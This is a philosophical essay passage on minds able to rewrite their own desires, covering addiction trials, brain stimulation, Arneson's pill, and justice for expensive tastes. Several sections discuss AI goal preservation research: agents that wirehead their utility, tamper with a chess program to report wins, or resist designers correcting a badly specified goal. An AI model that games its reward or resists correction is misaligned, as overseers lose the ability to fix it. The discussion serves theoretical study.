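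Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 adults in Copenhagen who did want to change. All had alcohol use disorder and obesity and were seeking treatment. At the start, they drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. Everyone could attend up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, and half also received semaglutide for 26 weeks, at doses rising to more than twice the highest in the earlier trial.

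| Change after 26 weeks | Semaglutide | Placebo | Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking days, percentage points | −41.1 | −26.4 | −13.7 (−22.0 to −5.4) |
| Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30 | −9.2 | −6.1 | −3.1 (−5.1 to −1.2) |
| Days without alcohol, percentage points | +38.9 | +27.6 | +10.1 (0.0 to 20.2) |

The drug therefore reduced heavy drinking by about four days a month more than placebo did. Heavy drinking in the semaglutide group fell by 41.1 percentage points, which is a reduction of more than two thirds, not the 41.1 per cent reported in NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026). A blood marker of alcohol use also fell in that group and stayed level on placebo, so the result does not depend entirely on what people remembered or admitted.

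The placebo group's craving fell two thirds as much as the semaglutide group's. Some of that drop may be due to the therapy, which included work on motivation and craving and is about as close as medicine comes to character planning. It may also reflect the ordinary ups and downs of drinking, since people tend to seek help when their drinking is at its worst.

It is less certain that semaglutide removes the desire to drink. Participants in Klausen and colleagues' trial wore blindfolds and headphones so that they would not recognise the click of the injection pen, but 57 per cent of those on semaglutide felt nauseous, against 7 per cent on placebo, so many could presumably guess which they were getting. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, note that nausea or feeling full might reduce drinking without changing what keeps the disorder going. A man who still wants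 wine but feels too sick to drink it has kept his desire and gained nausea as well. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation because it mostly passes, and the fall in craving in both trials supports their view.

According to Singh and Das, participants in a later trial of semaglutide tablets had fewer heavy drinking days and less craving in daily life, but the drug did not significantly reduce craving provoked in the laboratory, which was the trial's main measure. No randomised trial has yet shown that the benefits last once people stop taking the drug, so it may suppress the desire only while they take it.

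Psychiatric News' *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption* reports the researchers' warning that their results may not apply to people who drink for relief rather than reward. Singh and Das likewise think that weakening the appeal of alcohol is no substitute for dealing with the severe anxiety, trauma or insecure housing that keeps some people drinking. If a man who drank because he loved the feeling loses his craving, he gets his evenings back. If he drank because he was frightened of losing his flat, he is healthier for having stopped, but he is still about to lose the flat. In the Copenhagen trial, semaglutide modestly improved people's ratings of their general and psychological health but did not improve their overall quality of life.

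### Patients who turn up pleasure

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

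In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a calmer patient, whose doctors were treating his obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety by stimulating the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Once the doctors had found a setting that relieved his symptoms and left him in a normal mood, he asked them to turn it up so that he would feel happier. The doctors refused. His request was not obviously a symptom of anything. He had learned that he could be happier and wanted to be, and it is hard to say why a person should accept the mood his brain happens to produce.

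These two patients are weak evidence about a mind with complete control. Both were ill, and doctors wrote about them because their cases were unusual. Each could only turn one dial, or ask somebody else to turn it, and everything the current did not reach stayed the same. The woman pleaded with her family because she could increase the sensation but could not reduce her craving for it. A mind with power over both could have kept the enjoyment and removed the compulsion. It might also have removed its concern for its family, which was the only thing that made the woman want to stop.

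A change aimed at one desire can affect others. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders* describes experiments in which stimulating or damaging a brain region called the subthalamic nucleus made rats less motivated to take cocaine and more motivated to get food. Suber's machine would also risk changing other desires if it did not understand its own code.

### Wanting without liking

We can't safely infer that the woman kept turning the dial because it felt so good. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has spent much of his career showing the problem with this sort of inference, distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the pull it exerts, which depends heavily on dopamine. He measures liking in rats by their facial expressions, because they lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine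 will starve surrounded by food, yet they lick their lips as usual when someone puts sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat greedily without any sign that they enjoyed the food more.

Berridge's wanting is narrower than the everyday kind. It is a pull that a sight or smell can trigger, and it can be strong even in a person who has decided to avoid the thing. Frankfurt's unwilling addict feels it strongly. Semaglutide may act partly on this pull. Klausen and colleagues report that exenatide, an older drug of the same type, weakened the response of reward-related brain areas to alcohol cues, although it did not reduce heavy drinking in their earlier trial as a whole.

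The distinction also changes how we should interpret some famous animal experiments. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that press a lever for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a major reward pathway, for 24 hours or more until they collapse. It also repeats an unpublished story about a macaque that gripped the control so tightly that a mechanic had to pull it away with the motor from an aeroplane's landing gear. We can infer from their behaviour that these animals wanted the stimulation very badly, but not how much they liked it.

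If a mind that could adjust wanting and liking separately turned up only its wanting for company, it would seek out one friend after another and enjoy none of them. On a theory that explains desire in terms of action, it would want company more than ever and be getting it, so a simple desire-satisfaction theory would have to count its life as a great success. If the mind turned down only its wanting, it would never invite anyone but would be delighted when somebody visited. On a theory that explains desire in terms of pleasure, it would still desire company, though it did nothing to get it.

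For a lonely mind that expects to be alone for a long time, the safest edit may be to make itself want company less while keeping its ability to enjoy it, provided that it can also switch off the pain of being alone. It would no longer suffer from an unsatisfied desire, and it could still find out that it had been missing something. If desires grow stronger when their objects turn out to be satisfying, as *Desire's Own Reasons* argues, one good visit might be enough to make it want company again. If it had also deleted its ability to enjoy company, even daily visits for a year would not revive the desire.

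## The pill that would change what you care about

The drinkers in the Copenhagen trial wanted to lose their craving, and a lonely mind might be glad to lose a desire that hurts. People feel differently about losing their desire for the things they love. A mind with total power over its desires could stop caring about its friendships and work and instead want something easier to get, and it might be more satisfied afterwards. Its choice would depend on whether it judged the change by its current desires or by the ones it would end up with.

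### Two pills

In a 2006 thought experiment, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would immediately replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He knows that the new desires would be easy to satisfy, and that he would be better satisfied over his lifetime if he took the pill.

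Heathwood would refuse a similar offer from a billionaire, but leaves open what would make refusing rational. An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests an answer. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains that Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would want to murder people and would do it, so more people would die, which he now thinks is bad. It makes no difference to him that he would be pleased with the murders afterwards.

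Arneson can reason the same way if he cares about Sam himself. After taking the pill he would neglect Sam, and his present desires count heavily against that. But if he most wants to have satisfied desires, whatever they are for, the pill would give him what he wants now. Gandhi's reasoning therefore protects a desire about other people or the world much better than it protects the attachments of someone who mainly wants to be satisfied.

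What Gandhi has reason to do also depends on exactly what he wants. On the forum LessWrong, a user called erratio asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take a pill that made murder seem acceptable but left his other values alone, and imagines a serial killer hiding under his bed. If Gandhi wants as few murders as possible, and the killer will otherwise murder ten more people, he might have a reason to take the pill so that he could kill the killer. He has no such reason if he wants never to kill anyone himself.

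### Protecting a goal

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. He represents a system's goals by a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he reasons that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise that utility and not some other one. A machine that loved books would work against its original goal if it let an arsonist persuade it to burn them.

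Omohundro expects such systems to be eager to improve themselves but careful about how. A faster algorithm would help a machine for the rest of its existence, but a subtle mistake about its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. So he thinks it would study itself closely before changing anything.

He also discusses a chess robot with an internal counter that records how many games it has won. If its goal is to maximize the count, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number. If its goal is to win games, tampering with the counter achieves nothing. A robot with the first goal is like the Arneson who wants satisfied desires, and a robot with the second is like the Arneson who loves Sam.

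Omohundro allows for three exceptions. A system whose goal is for its own stored utility function to equal zero could achieve this only by rewriting itself. A system short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. A system might also give itself a desire to punish anyone who harmed it, even when doing so would hurt itself, and then show this desire to its rivals so that they left it alone. He considers the last exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, the most interesting.

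### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument mathematically and shows that it works for only one of three kinds of agent.

In their model, the agent acts and then perceives something at each time step. With each action, it chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any utility function, so it has complete power over its goals.

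Let the history hₖ be everything the agent has done in the world and perceived up to step k. Let uₖ be the agent's utility function at step k, which gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores for all future steps but gives later ones less weight, multiplying a score n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

The agent also has to predict what it will do later. Eᵢ is the average outcome it expects if it assumes that it will keep using its present rule for choosing actions, whatever changes it makes to itself. Eᵣ is the average outcome it expects if it recognises that a changed self would act differently. The table gives the value each kind of agent assigns to an action at step t, where the sum runs over every step k from t onwards.

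| Agent | Value of an action | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Eᵢ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)] | How the future scores by whatever utility function the agent has by then |
| Ignorant | Eᵢ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)] | How the future would score by its present utility function if changing itself did not affect its behaviour |
| Realistic | Eᵣ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)] | How the future scores by its present utility function, given how its changed self would behave |

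The hedonistic agent wants to rate its situation highly at every future moment, by the standards it has at that moment. Despite its name, it doesn't have to feel any pleasure.

Suppose the lonely mind's utility function scores only how much company it has, and γ is 0.99. A score of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the mind keeps looking for friends, it will score 0.6 at each step, for a total of 60. It could instead take a pill that makes it give everything a score of 1. It would then stop looking for friends, and its old utility function would score the result at 0.1 a step, for a total of 10. (These totals start from the first step after the choice.)

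The hedonistic agent compares 100 with 60 and takes the pill. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can never do better than to adopt a utility function that scores everything at 1. The realistic agent compares 10 with 60 and refuses. The ignorant agent wrongly assumes that it would keep looking for friends after taking the pill, so it values both options at 60. It is therefore indifferent between them, and may take the pill and end up with 10.

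Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would use the command and then care only about stopping anyone from changing it back. A realistic agent would not use it, because its future self would then win fewer games. But their proof covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win.

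The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent starts by choosing perfectly according to its first utility function, u₁. If it turned itself into a successor that might perceive something and then choose worse by u₁, its expected score by u₁ would fall. A perfect chooser would not do this, so its successor must also choose perfectly by u₁. The same reasoning applies to every later successor. The agent may still make changes that don't lower its expected score by u₁, such as computing the same decisions faster.

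Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that one of the best policies is for the agent to leave itself alone. Everitt and colleagues show that every best policy makes only harmless changes. They admit that realistic agents perform well almost by definition, because performance is measured by u₁, which those agents are trying to maximise. But they also show that this aim is enough to prevent harmful changes, so nobody has to give the agent a separate dislike of changing itself.

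### Desires that the proof leaves out

The proof assumes modification-independence, which means that the utility function can score the agent's actions in the world and its perceptions, but not which utility function it has. The agent therefore cannot have second-order desires, such as the unwilling addict's wish to lose his craving or, on Yu's account, the pilot Faith's wish to keep her ambition.

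Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent's changes to itself don't affect what it perceives. If feeling lonely counts as a perception, then in their model deleting the desire for company can't make the feeling go away. The lonely mind in the example above fits the model only because company is all it cares about. A mind that was also in pain might reasonably choose differently.

Suppose the mind wants company with a strength of 10 and wants to be free of the pain of being alone with a strength of 5. It has a 20 per cent chance of finding company, and for simplicity we assume the pain will last even if it does. If it keeps its desire for company, its expected score is 0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3. If it deletes that desire, it will stop looking for company and stop hurting, so it will score 0. Judged by its present desires, it should delete its desire for company. Like Gandhi, it is realistic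 about what the change would do, but one of its present desires gives it a reason to get rid of another.

Other people's reactions can also give an agent a reason to change what it wants. *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993) opens with everyday advice, such as telling someone they would win more if they didn't want to win so badly. Similarly, a lonely mind whose eagerness for company puts people off may get more company by wanting it less. The model rules out this case too, because changing itself would change what the agent perceives.

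Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on how this affects an AI that has to deal with others. In one of their examples, a machine that wants only paperclips changes itself to care about other things too. It realises that its programmers may suspect it of pretending, so it makes its code easier to read. The plan works only if the change is real, or at least looks real to people who can inspect the code.

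In a comment on erratio's post, a reader called Mestroyer imagines that Alex has a talent for painting but wants good music to exist, while Beth has a talent for composing but wants good paintings to exist. If they swapped goals, Alex would happily paint, Beth would happily compose, and each would get what they originally wanted. They could instead promise to work for each other, but either might cheat, which neither would want to do after swapping goals.

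Alex and Beth would each give up a goal in order to achieve it, so an agent that judges everything by its present goals may still end up without them. This is risky because Alex will no longer care about music once he swaps, so if Beth stops composing, he will not try to persuade her to start again. Someone who changes a desire for strategic reasons needs to be confident that the strategy will keep working after he stops caring whether it does.

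### Agents that make small mistakes

An agent that wants to keep its goals may still fail to. Arbital notes that a less advanced agent might not know which changes to itself would preserve its goals, and would then have to choose between taking a risk and not improving itself. Suber's machine is in this position because it cannot predict what most of its edits will do to its mind.

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found a problem even for agents that understand their edits. They kept Everitt and colleagues' model but dropped the requirement that the agent choose perfectly. Their agent's first choice has an expected value within some small amount, ε, of the best available. The same limit could hold at every later step if the agent could not modify itself, but if it can, its expected loss from step t onwards can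 be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ).

The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, it counts a loss of δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ, so an agent willing to be wrong by ε today will accept a much bigger loss far in the future. Suppose the lonely mind has a γ of 0.99 and is careless enough to miss the best option by 1 point out of 100. The loss it may accept doubles about every 69 steps and reaches the full 100 after about 460 steps, by which time the mind could be disregarding company completely.

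Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but whose utility function or beliefs about the world are slightly wrong, or that are slightly too impatient. In this one respect, having a slightly wrong goal is less dangerous than pursuing the right goal a little carelessly. An agent with any of these faults would do worse than one without them, but it would not get worse over time, because it would never turn itself into something that did badly in its own judgment.

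These figures are for the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every careless agent would deteriorate this much. Whether the agent should mind also depends on why it discounts the future. If it really cares very little about what happens 460 steps from now, it has lost only 1 point by its own measure. If it cares as much about the distant future as the near future, and discounts the distant future only because it is too hard to calculate, the loss is serious.

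In desire surfing, the machine's desires drift because its edits have side effects. Tětek and colleagues' agent could foresee exactly what it would become and not care enough to prevent it. Knowing that it was prone to small errors might not help the agent, because it could make the same errors in deciding what to do about them.

### Giving future desires a say

Even a perfectly rational agent of the realistic kind gives no weight to the desires it would acquire by changing, which can seem unfair to its future self. In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist imagines someone considering marriage. If she marries, she will prefer to be single, and if she stays single, she will prefer to be married. Bykvist argues that how good each life is for her depends on how she would feel about it while leading it, not on how she would feel about it while leading the other.

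This seems to favour taking Arneson's pill, since he would be perfectly happy with his sermons afterwards. But the years he has spent loving Sam are part of his life whether or not he takes it, so his present attachments may still count for something.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people compromise by choosing according to a weighted average of what they value at different times, including the past and the future. He allows that different people may reasonably use different weights. The economist Douglas Bernheim and his colleagues use a similar idea in "A Theory of Chosen Preferences" (2021), in which people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their own experiences. Each person gives some weight to her present worldview and some to the one she expects to have, depending on a trait they call mindset flexibility. Their theory is meant to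 explain how people choose, so it does not tell anyone how flexible to be.

We can apply this to the lonely mind. Let w be the weight it gives its present values, leaving 1 − w for the values it would have after taking the pill. If it refuses, its present values persist and it scores 60, whatever w is. If it takes the pill, it scores 10 by its present values and 100 by its new ones:

10w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 90w

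This is more than 60 when w is less than 4/9. A hedonistic agent in effect sets w to 0, and a realistic agent sets it to 1. A mind that gave both sets of values equal weight would score the pill at 55 and narrowly refuse it.

Any particular w is difficult to justify. A realistic agent could defend w = 1 on the grounds that nobody has the new values yet, and nobody ever will if it refuses. But the same reasoning could justify a 25-year-old in saving nothing for her old age. Someone could instead ignore only the desires that depend on the choice, as one version of the reactive view does. A mind with complete power over itself would then ignore all its future desires, so w would still be 1.

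Another approach is to weight each set of values by how long the person has it. Suppose a woman has had her present values for 30 years and has 40 years left to live. Then w, the weight on her present values, is 30/70, which is just under 4/9, so she should take the pill. If she waits two years, w rises to 32/70, which is just over 4/9, so she should refuse, even if both options score the same as before. It is hard to believe that a two-year delay could reverse what she should do. A mind that expected to live forever would give its present values almost no weight.

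It seems more sensible to let w depend on why the values would change. If a student expects to love opera once she understands it better, she has some reason to defer to her future taste, as she might to a friend who knows more about music. Suber's machine that examined joy and came to prefer tranquillity would deserve the same deference. The lonely mind would learn nothing about company or solitude from the pill, so its new values would get little weight and w would be close to 1. But deciding whether someone understands something better, rather than just feels differently about it, may require a view about what is really worth wanting.

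Even with an agreed w, the calculation requires a common scale for the two sets of values. In Everitt and colleagues' model, no utility function can give a score above 1, which caps the pill's total at 100. Without the cap, the mind could design a pill that made it want things twice as intensely. If that pill scored 200 by the new values, the mind would take it whenever w was less than 14/19, or about 0.74. Most people would be sad for a friend who swallowed Arneson's pill by accident, but if we can't compare the scores at all, we should be neither glad nor sad for him.

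A mind with total power could also change w. If it set w to 1, it would have good reason to keep it there, because a lower w might lead it to take pills that were bad by its present values. If it set w to 0.3, it would take the lonely mind's pill and then perhaps look for a better one. Any standard it used to choose w would be something else it already cared about, just as Peer had to rely on one desire to choose another.

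### Desires the mind began with

Omohundro's argument gives us a reason to doubt that a mind with complete power over itself would have only fleeting desires. If it cares about things outside itself and understands what its edits would do, it could keep the same goals for thousands of years, even though it could change them at any moment. Unlike most people's desires, its desires would be stable by choice.

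This stability differs from the volitional necessity that stops the mother in Frankfurt's example from giving up her child. The realistic agent keeps its goal only because keeping it works, and would exchange the goal without hesitation if that worked better, as Alex and Beth do.

The argument also needs an agent that already wants something. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. Everitt and colleagues' agent has u₁ from the first step, and the proof holds for any u₁. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a badly specified u₁ would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers had meant it to keep learning what to value, it might change itself to stop learning.

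Gandhi is right to refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, but we think so largely because we agree with him about murder. If he had started out wanting to kill people, he would have had the same reason to refuse a pill that would make him peaceful. A mind whose only desire was to count blades of grass would also have the same reason to keep that desire. Goal preservation explains why a mind would keep its desires, but not whether those desires are worth having.

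## Louis and his expensive tastes: claims based on needs one could drop

Suppose the lonely mind asks its neighbours to spend some of their evenings with it. They could reply that it should stop wanting company, which would be no burden to it and would save them the trouble. Nobody could sensibly say this to a lonely human being. But political philosophers have long debated a milder version of this reply, given to people who need more than others because their tastes are expensive.

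### Louis

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man drawing up his will. His children include a blind child, a playboy with expensive tastes, and a poet with humble needs. To make them equally well off, he will have to leave them different amounts, but if he wants them to have equal resources and their wealth is already roughly equal, he may well divide his money equally. Most people think the blind child has a claim to more than the others, but few think the same of someone who needs champagne to be as happy as his friends are with beer. Dworkin treats this as a serious problem for the view that equality means equality of welfare.

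Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, whom Cohen discusses at length in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989). Louis deliberately cultivates refined tastes until he needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin would not give him extra money, because that would be more than his fair share of resources, and a fair share doesn't depend on how much welfare someone gets from it. Dworkin treats tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as part of the person's circumstances. He thinks society should compensate people for bad circumstances but not, as a rule, for expensive tastes.

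John Rawls reached a similar conclusion. He compared a man who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without fine wines and exotic dishes. Rawls thought that compensating the second man would treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires", although they have some part in forming their ends and can take responsibility for them. Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with what Rawls says about effort. Rawls gives people no extra reward for trying hard, because nobody can tell how much of their effort is due to good fortune, yet he holds them fully responsible for tastes that they only partly control. That objection is much weaker when applied to a mind that can rewrite its tastes and its capacity for effort whenever it likes.

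### An argument against helping

The neighbours could state their case like this:

1. A need supports a claim on others only if its holder cannot remove it at no cost.
2. A mind capable of complete self-modification can remove any of its needs at no cost.
3. Therefore, the needs of such a mind support no claims on others.

The mind may not be able to remove all its needs. Suber's machine runs on electricity, and no change to its desires will let it run without power. It could stop wanting to survive, and then it would not mind a power failure, but the failure would still shut it down.

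The phrase "at no cost" is also unclear. A mind may be able to delete a desire without effort and still lose something it values. Cohen discusses someone who loves the music of Alban Berg and can't afford to hear it. Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that a person wishes he didn't have, which he treats as handicaps, but the Berg lover is glad to love the music and regrets only that it is expensive. Cohen imagines offering people like him a free therapy that would remove the taste. He says those who accept should get the therapy, even if they give up the taste with some regret. But he thinks it might be right to provide a concert hall for those who refuse.

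The lonely mind is like the Berg lover if it values company and not merely relief from loneliness. Deleting the desire would be free, as the therapy is, but by its present values the mind would be giving up something important. (The fox and the Stoic raised the question of whether this would still count as a loss afterwards.) The neighbours could insist on ignoring any loss that the mind would no longer notice. The second premise would then be true of most desires, but the first would be much harder to accept, because it would mean that people lose their claim to help with anything they love as soon as someone invents a painless way to stop loving it.

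Unlike the Berg lover, a mind with this power could keep valuing company and delete only the distress of being without it. The neighbours might reasonably expect it to do at least that before asking them to spend their evenings with it. It would then have to base its request on the lack of company itself, which is a weaker basis than misery for anyone who thinks welfare is a matter of how people feel.

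Some painful feelings support no claim to compensation, even though the person who has them never chose them. Cohen takes from Scanlon the example of a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty. It seems odd to compensate him, since he thinks he ought to feel guilty and would not get rid of the feeling if he could. Cohen therefore limits compensation to disadvantages that do not reflect the sufferer's choice and that the sufferer would choose not to have. We usually have to guess what human beings would choose, but we don't have to guess about a mind that could delete its grief for a dead friend, knows how to do so and keeps it anyway.

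### Whether it matters that the need is removable

Other parts of Cohen's theory favour the neighbours. He thinks egalitarians should ask whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage and whether they could now overcome it. Someone who could not have avoided it but can now overcome it may ask for help with the cost of doing so, or for compensation instead, but only if that would be cheaper.

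Cohen's example of an unavoidable taste is Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul has always hated fishing and can't help it, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. Dworkin would not, because Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Suppose Paul's equipment costs £500, and a £200 course would make him love fishing. By Cohen's rule, Paul could ask for £200, or for nothing if he could make himself love fishing for free. This is hard to reconcile with building a concert hall for people who have refused a free therapy, and Cohen concedes that his proposal is crude.

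Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, proposed a theory even less favourable to the mind. Arneson says Dworkin had treated two questions as one: whether justice concerns opportunities or outcomes, and whether to measure them in welfare or resources. Arneson's answer was equal opportunity for welfare. On this view, Louis had the same opportunity as everyone else and used it to acquire a taste for claret, so others owe him nothing.

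Under this theory, a mind that can want whatever it has enjoys almost unlimited opportunity for welfare, however little it owns. If justice required only that everyone have equal opportunity for welfare, the neighbours could refuse to give it their evenings and also take away its books, because it could be just as satisfied without them. A defender might count only the opportunities that someone could reasonably be expected to take, and say that the mind can't reasonably be expected to give up everything it cares about. But the theory would then need a separate account of which desires a mind may reasonably keep.

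Cohen offers two cases that count against measuring only opportunity for welfare. In the first, Jude has very modest desires until he reads Hemingway and develops a taste for bullfights. He now needs more money than before, though still less than most people. Equal opportunity for welfare would keep him poor, because he could have suppressed the new taste. Cohen sees no obvious injustice in giving him enough to travel to Spain, since he would still have fewer resources than others and no more welfare. But Cohen accepts that Jude might have to take a somewhat smaller income than theirs. The second case is Dickens's Tiny Tim, who cannot walk properly but is so cheerful that he needs very little to be happy. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair anyway.

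Tiny Tim's case is a good reason to reject the first premise. He has a claim to the wheelchair because he can't get about without one, and he would still have that claim if he could choose how much to mind. Likewise, a mind that loses access to its memories has a claim to help in recovering them, even if it could make itself content without a past. The neighbours' argument works better for needs that consist only of wanting something, and it is debatable whether the need for company is one of those.

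According to a Stanford reading list, Elizabeth Anderson objects that equality of opportunity for welfare focuses on distribution at the expense of egalitarian relationships. She argues that such relationships may require compensating even people who are responsible for their situation. Neighbours who answer the mind's every request by telling it to want less are hardly treating it as an equal, even if it could do so.

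### Urgency

The neighbours might do better to ask how important the need is, regardless of who controls it. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) contrasts objective standards for comparing people's claims with subjective ones, which depend only on people's preferences. He thinks subjective standards give badly counterintuitive results. In an example that Cohen quotes, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Others may have a strong duty to help him get enough to eat, but his caring as much about the monument doesn't by itself make their duty to help with it equally strong.

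Under an objective standard, if company matters as much as a decent diet, the lonely mind's claim to it does not weaken just because the mind could stop caring. Nor would the claim grow stronger if the mind made itself want company a thousand times more. But Scanlon also explains why expensive tastes have weak claims, and that explanation is a greater threat to the lonely mind's claim. He thinks it matters little whether a person chose a taste or drifted into it. The fact that someone could have chosen it shows that it is the kind of interest people might never have had, and so is peripheral.

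A mind with complete power over itself could have lacked any one of its interests. If we apply Scanlon's test to what such minds could lack, all their interests are peripheral, including their interest in avoiding pain. If we instead apply it to what people in general could lack, the mind keeps its claim to be free from pain, but only because human beings happen to be unable to rid themselves of their interest in avoiding it.

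Cohen's reply to Scanlon avoids this choice. Scanlon considers religion as a possible counterexample, since some people have no interest in it, yet believers have an urgent claim to practise theirs without interference. He suggests that the claim is urgent only because religion, or something like it, is central to everyone's life. Cohen can't find anything relevantly similar in every normal life, so he thinks the counterexample stands. If Cohen is right, an optional interest can still support an urgent claim. Scanlon himself calls the reasons for preferring objective standards inconclusive and possibly circular, so the neighbours should be careful about resting their whole case on an objective standard.

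### The tormented mind

Suppose a man sends the mind a signal that causes it agony. The mind could switch off its pain at any moment, without effort or side effects, but has not done so. The man says its suffering is its own choice and that he is doing nothing wrong.

The tormentor is misusing the neighbours' argument. Cohen uses his questions about avoiding and overcoming a disadvantage to decide whether justice requires redistribution. They apply when someone is badly off and others would have to give something up to help. The tormentor is only being asked to stop, not to give up his evenings or his money. The believer's claim to have his worship left alone is much stronger than his claim to have others pay for his monument. Similarly, the mind can have a claim not to be hurt even if it has no claim to be helped.

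Another difference is that the tormentor is causing the mind's suffering, while the neighbours did not cause its loneliness. The mind's ability to edit itself gives him no better excuse, just as a pickpocket has no better excuse when his victim could easily have sewn up his pockets. If the mind had to edit itself whenever someone chose to hurt it, that person would in effect be deciding what the mind was like.

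The mind might have left its pain on because pain warns it of damage, because it has not found the relevant code, or because it refuses to rebuild itself to suit a bully. The man still has his duty in all three cases. He would do no wrong, or much less wrong, if the mind had knowingly told him he could carry on, but the mind does not agree to an injury just by being able to escape it.

Suppose the mind does switch off the pain after one second. The man has caused much less suffering, and he causes no more if he keeps sending the signal. A will theorist of rights can still say that he is wronging the mind, because it has never waived its claim that he stay out. An interest theorist has to find some other interest that he is damaging, such as the mind's interest in controlling what enters it. The case of a slave conditioned not to want freedom raises the harder question of whether a claim can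 remain after every desire behind it is gone.

The mind's power to turn off its pain may still affect what the man owes it afterwards. If it left the pain on for a year just to collect more compensation, a court might award it less than it asked for. Courts often reduce damages for losses the victim could easily have avoided, while still treating the injury as wrongful.

Claims not to be harmed can also depend on where a vulnerability came from. Suppose the mind edits itself so that seeing anyone wear green causes it agony. A woman who walks past in a green coat now hurts it as badly as the tormentor did. If the mind had always been like this, she might have a duty to wear something else. But the mind created the sensitivity and can remove it. If everyone had to accommodate it, the mind could control what other people wore by choosing what to find unbearable. The tormentor's signal also has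 no purpose except to hurt, while wearing the coat was harmless until the mind changed itself.

### Utility monsters

The mind that can't bear green has increased its demands on others by giving itself a new need. In 1974, Robert Nozick described a creature with enormous demands, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total welfare. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it, so utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick did not suppose that his monster made itself this way, but a mind with complete power over itself might turn itself into one.

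Whether it would gain by doing so depends on how others divide resources. Suppose a person and a mind share 100 units of electricity, and the person gets 1 point of welfare from each unit. The table gives the mind's share under three rules.

| Welfare the mind gets from each unit | Equal welfare | Greatest total welfare | Equal resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ point | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 point | 50 | Any share | 50 |
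| 4 points | 20 | 100 | 50 |

The mind gets more by making itself easier to please if the aim is the greatest total welfare, and by becoming harder to please, like Louis, if the aim is equal welfare. Louis loses welfare this way. At ¼ point per unit, he and the other person end up with 20 points each, when they could have had 50. A mind could avoid that loss by making itself hard to please just before the division and changing back just afterwards. It would then have 80 units and 80 points, and the other person would have 20 of each. Louis can't do this because he can't drop his taste for claret on the day the money arrives.

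Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computer-based minds could come to resemble Nozick's utility monster. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more because of its higher moral status. A super-beneficiary might feel pleasures more intense than any human's, or have desires that are very strong or extremely easy to satisfy. For example, it might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a certain red button at least once.

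This last possibility gives utilitarians a partial answer to a monster that can edit itself. If total welfare is all that matters, the monster should make itself want fourteen stars, as strongly as it likes, and leave most of the electricity to the person rather than take it all. A monster that insists on satisfying a desire that takes a lot of electricity is wasting resources, much as Louis does.

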